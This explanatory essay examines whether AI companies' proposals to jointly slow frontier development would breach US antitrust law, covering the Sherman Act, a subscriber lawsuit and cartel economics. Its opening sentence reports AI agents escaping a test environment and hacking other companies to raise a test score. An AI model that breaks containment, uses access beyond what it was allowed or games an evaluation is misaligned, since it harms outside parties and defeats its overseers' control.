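On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

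The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that they wanted help because any developer that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

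Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates the plan:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States seeks an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

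Talks among rivals about how fast to develop AI could break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably. On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

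OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported the next day. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the work had been going on for several weeks and needed no antitrust exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. President Trump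 rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

Trump preferred self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four practices: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these requires the companies to slow down, and several of their safeguards already existed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it is unlikely to be enforceable in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as if nothing more were needed.

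In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Pachocki suggested that each developer voluntarily and separately adopt "common limits" on its models, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

After four months of statements, the developers were still discussing what to measure. One of the measures Pachocki had proposed was pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve problems, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model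 much better at hacking.

### Why rivals may not agree to improve more slowly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains somebody. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever the motive. Two bakeries break the law if they agree on the price of bread, or agree to bake fewer loaves so that the price rises, even if they think the new price is fair.

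An agreement to improve a product more slowly can hurt customers, because they pay the same money for a worse product than they would otherwise get. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which works roughly like this:

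1. The person suing shows that the agreement harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible.
3. The person suing can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing.
4. If the question is still open, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

The companies' part is difficult for AI developers because the obvious benefit of a slowdown is that fewer people get hurt, and a court may refuse to count that. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition,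 so anyone who thinks competition is harmful in their industry has to take that argument to Congress.

AI developers who say competition is forcing them to build dangerous models are making much the same argument as the engineers. A better argument is that their agreement makes competition work. Customers can't tell how safe a model is, and a common test would let them compare models, which would give each company more reason to improve safety. This is a decent defence of shared tests, but a much weaker one of a shared limit on how capable models may be.

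Companies may lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, but White House approval of an agreement among themselves gives them less protection. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that the tacit approval of government officials did not give oil companies immunity from antitrust law. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the president's hosting of the signing may not protect everything they discuss.

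### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement and treble damages (three times the subscribers' losses). If a $20 subscription would have become 10 percent more useful this year under full competition but improves by only 5 percent, the subscriber gets less for the same price.

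The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also use Amodei's mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, it will give companies a bad incentive to cooperate quietly, since asking in public whether they may cooperate would create evidence against them.

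The case has obvious weaknesses. A company can agree with an essay without agreeing to act on it. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety, which needn't involve any slowdown. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier come close to a deal to test each other's models for flaws, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. To collect damages, the subscribers would also have to show a loss, which is difficult when nobody knows how fast the models would otherwise have improved. But a court can forbid an agreement that merely threatens a loss, so the plaintiffs could win an order against the agreement even if they couldn't collect damages.

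The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decide by private agreement how safe it should be. He and Amodei disagree mainly about who should decide. The plaintiffs say they would not object if the companies asked Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption.

Press coverage had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

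### Why few firms can slow down, and why that is a problem

An agreement is easier to keep when few firms have to keep it. Economists use a simple model of cartels to show why. Suppose *n* equal firms share a market that yields a profit of *M* a month as long as they all respect a deal. A firm that breaks the deal takes the whole *M* for one month, until the others notice. After that they compete so hard that nobody earns anything. Let *δ* be what a dollar next month is worth to a firm today. Keeping the deal forever is then worth

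(*M*/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)),

while breaking it is worth *M*. Firms keep the deal if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The agreement can hold among four firms only if *δ* is at least 0.75, and among twenty only if it is at least 0.95. If each firm values next month's dollar at 90 cents, perhaps because it suspects the market will soon change, the agreement can hold among four firms but not among twenty. Faster detection makes the agreement easier to sustain, since a firm caught within a week gains less by cheating. The model fails if one breach could give a developer a permanent lead, as in the 2013 race model's winner-takes-all contest, because the other firms could never punish that developer.

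The formula is the same whether the firms have agreed to be careful or to overcharge. They also have a selfish reason to slow down. If four firms each spent $25 billion a year on research and development, as OpenAI may, and all cut that by a fifth, each would save $5 billion a year without losing customers to the others. An executive who fears a catastrophe and one who wants higher profits could both support that agreement, and outsiders would have trouble telling their motives apart.

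The greater harm is to accountability, because companies that depend on each other's restraint may become reluctant to expose each other's failures. A pacing agreement would get the leaders of the main developers used to acting together, even though it isn't a plot to seize power. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a small chance of them acting together cancelled the whole benefit of having four developers.

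How much rivalry disappears depends on what the developers agree to slow. If they only delay releases, their internal models will keep improving and everyone else will fall further behind, which makes the developers' exclusive access to the best models a bigger problem. Slowing development itself does more for safety and concentrates power less, because the gap need not grow and the makers of open-weight models can catch up.

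However, if the leaders stopped advancing, the makers of open-weight models would catch up within months. The agreement would then have to expand from four firms to a dozen, some of them in China, or lose most of its value. This is presumably why the July statement called for an international effort.

### An exemption, guidance or neither

The best argument for an exemption is that companies need certainty. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may want to ask its rivals to hold back similar models for a month. If asking could lead to treble damages, its lawyers may stop it. Congress could remove that risk by law, whatever the courts have said about engineers, and only a law would reliably stop private suits like *Buist*.

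Opponents think an exemption would protect the companies that already lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly.

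The charge that limits protect the leading developers from competition is stronger against requirements that apply to every developer than against a voluntary limit on the leaders alone, which would let competitors catch up. If an annual audit cost $20 million, it would take less than 0.1% of OpenAI's estimated research spending, but half the budget of a start-up with $40 million. Applying the requirement only to the largest developers would avoid most of this harm.

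In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to sue over a plan the company has described.

One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise, and perhaps forbidden by the *Professional Engineers* decision. That expert still preferred guidance to legislation, because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so the survey is a better guide to the arguments than to how many lawyers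 accept each one.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law already leaves the developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing or for sharing accident reports, which have a good chance under the rule of reason anyway. It looks inadequate for a joint limit on capability, because a business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs and subscribers could still sue. The developers would need a law, and if Congress is going to pass one, it could set the limit itself instead of letting the companies agree on one. One of the Chamber's experts favoured regulation in advance for a similar reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. The Trump administration has so far refused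 to do either.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Since a good motive is easy to claim, any test has to look at the terms:

| | Safety agreement | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Published in enough detail to check | Secret or vague |
| Verification | Outsiders check compliance and can report breaches | Members watch each other |
| Scope | Specific dangerous work | Whatever is expensive to compete on |
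| Duration | Ends on a set date unless an outside body renews it | Lasts until somebody cheats |
| Prices and entry | No effect on prices, and newcomers face no extra barrier | Higher prices or fewer newcomers |

Publishing the terms is not enough. The engineers had put their ban on price competition in their public code of ethics.

Verification is probably the hardest requirement to meet. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and to say whether they relied on redacted material, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence from its rivals and therefore from everyone else. Antitrust law is another reason for some secrecy, because competitors who know each other's plans can collude more easily. An independent body could collect the details from each developer and publish only whether each one had complied.

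Anthropic has started to supply some of what such a body would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

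The parties would have to define research computing before they could limit it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade. But it would restrict safety research and public access to models, so they propose a narrower definition. In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little, because companies would relabel their work to escape the limit. An antitrust lawyer would rather count too little, because rivals stop competing in each activity the limit covers.

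Each of Pachocki's limits lasts only until a developer can monitor its models well enough. If the developers judge this themselves, they could claim their monitoring was good enough as soon as waiting became expensive, or keep a profitable limit for years. A fixed end date would prevent the second problem, and an outside judge would help with both.

His suggestion that each developer adopt the limits individually may also be safer in court, because a company can lawfully decide on its own to match what a rival has announced. That protection is weaker if the companies agreed on the numbers beforehand. A newcomer that reaches the limit will eventually have to respect it too. A government can require that by law, but if the established developers used their chips, clouds or app stores to force it on a newcomer, they would be behaving like a cartel even if the limit was sensible.
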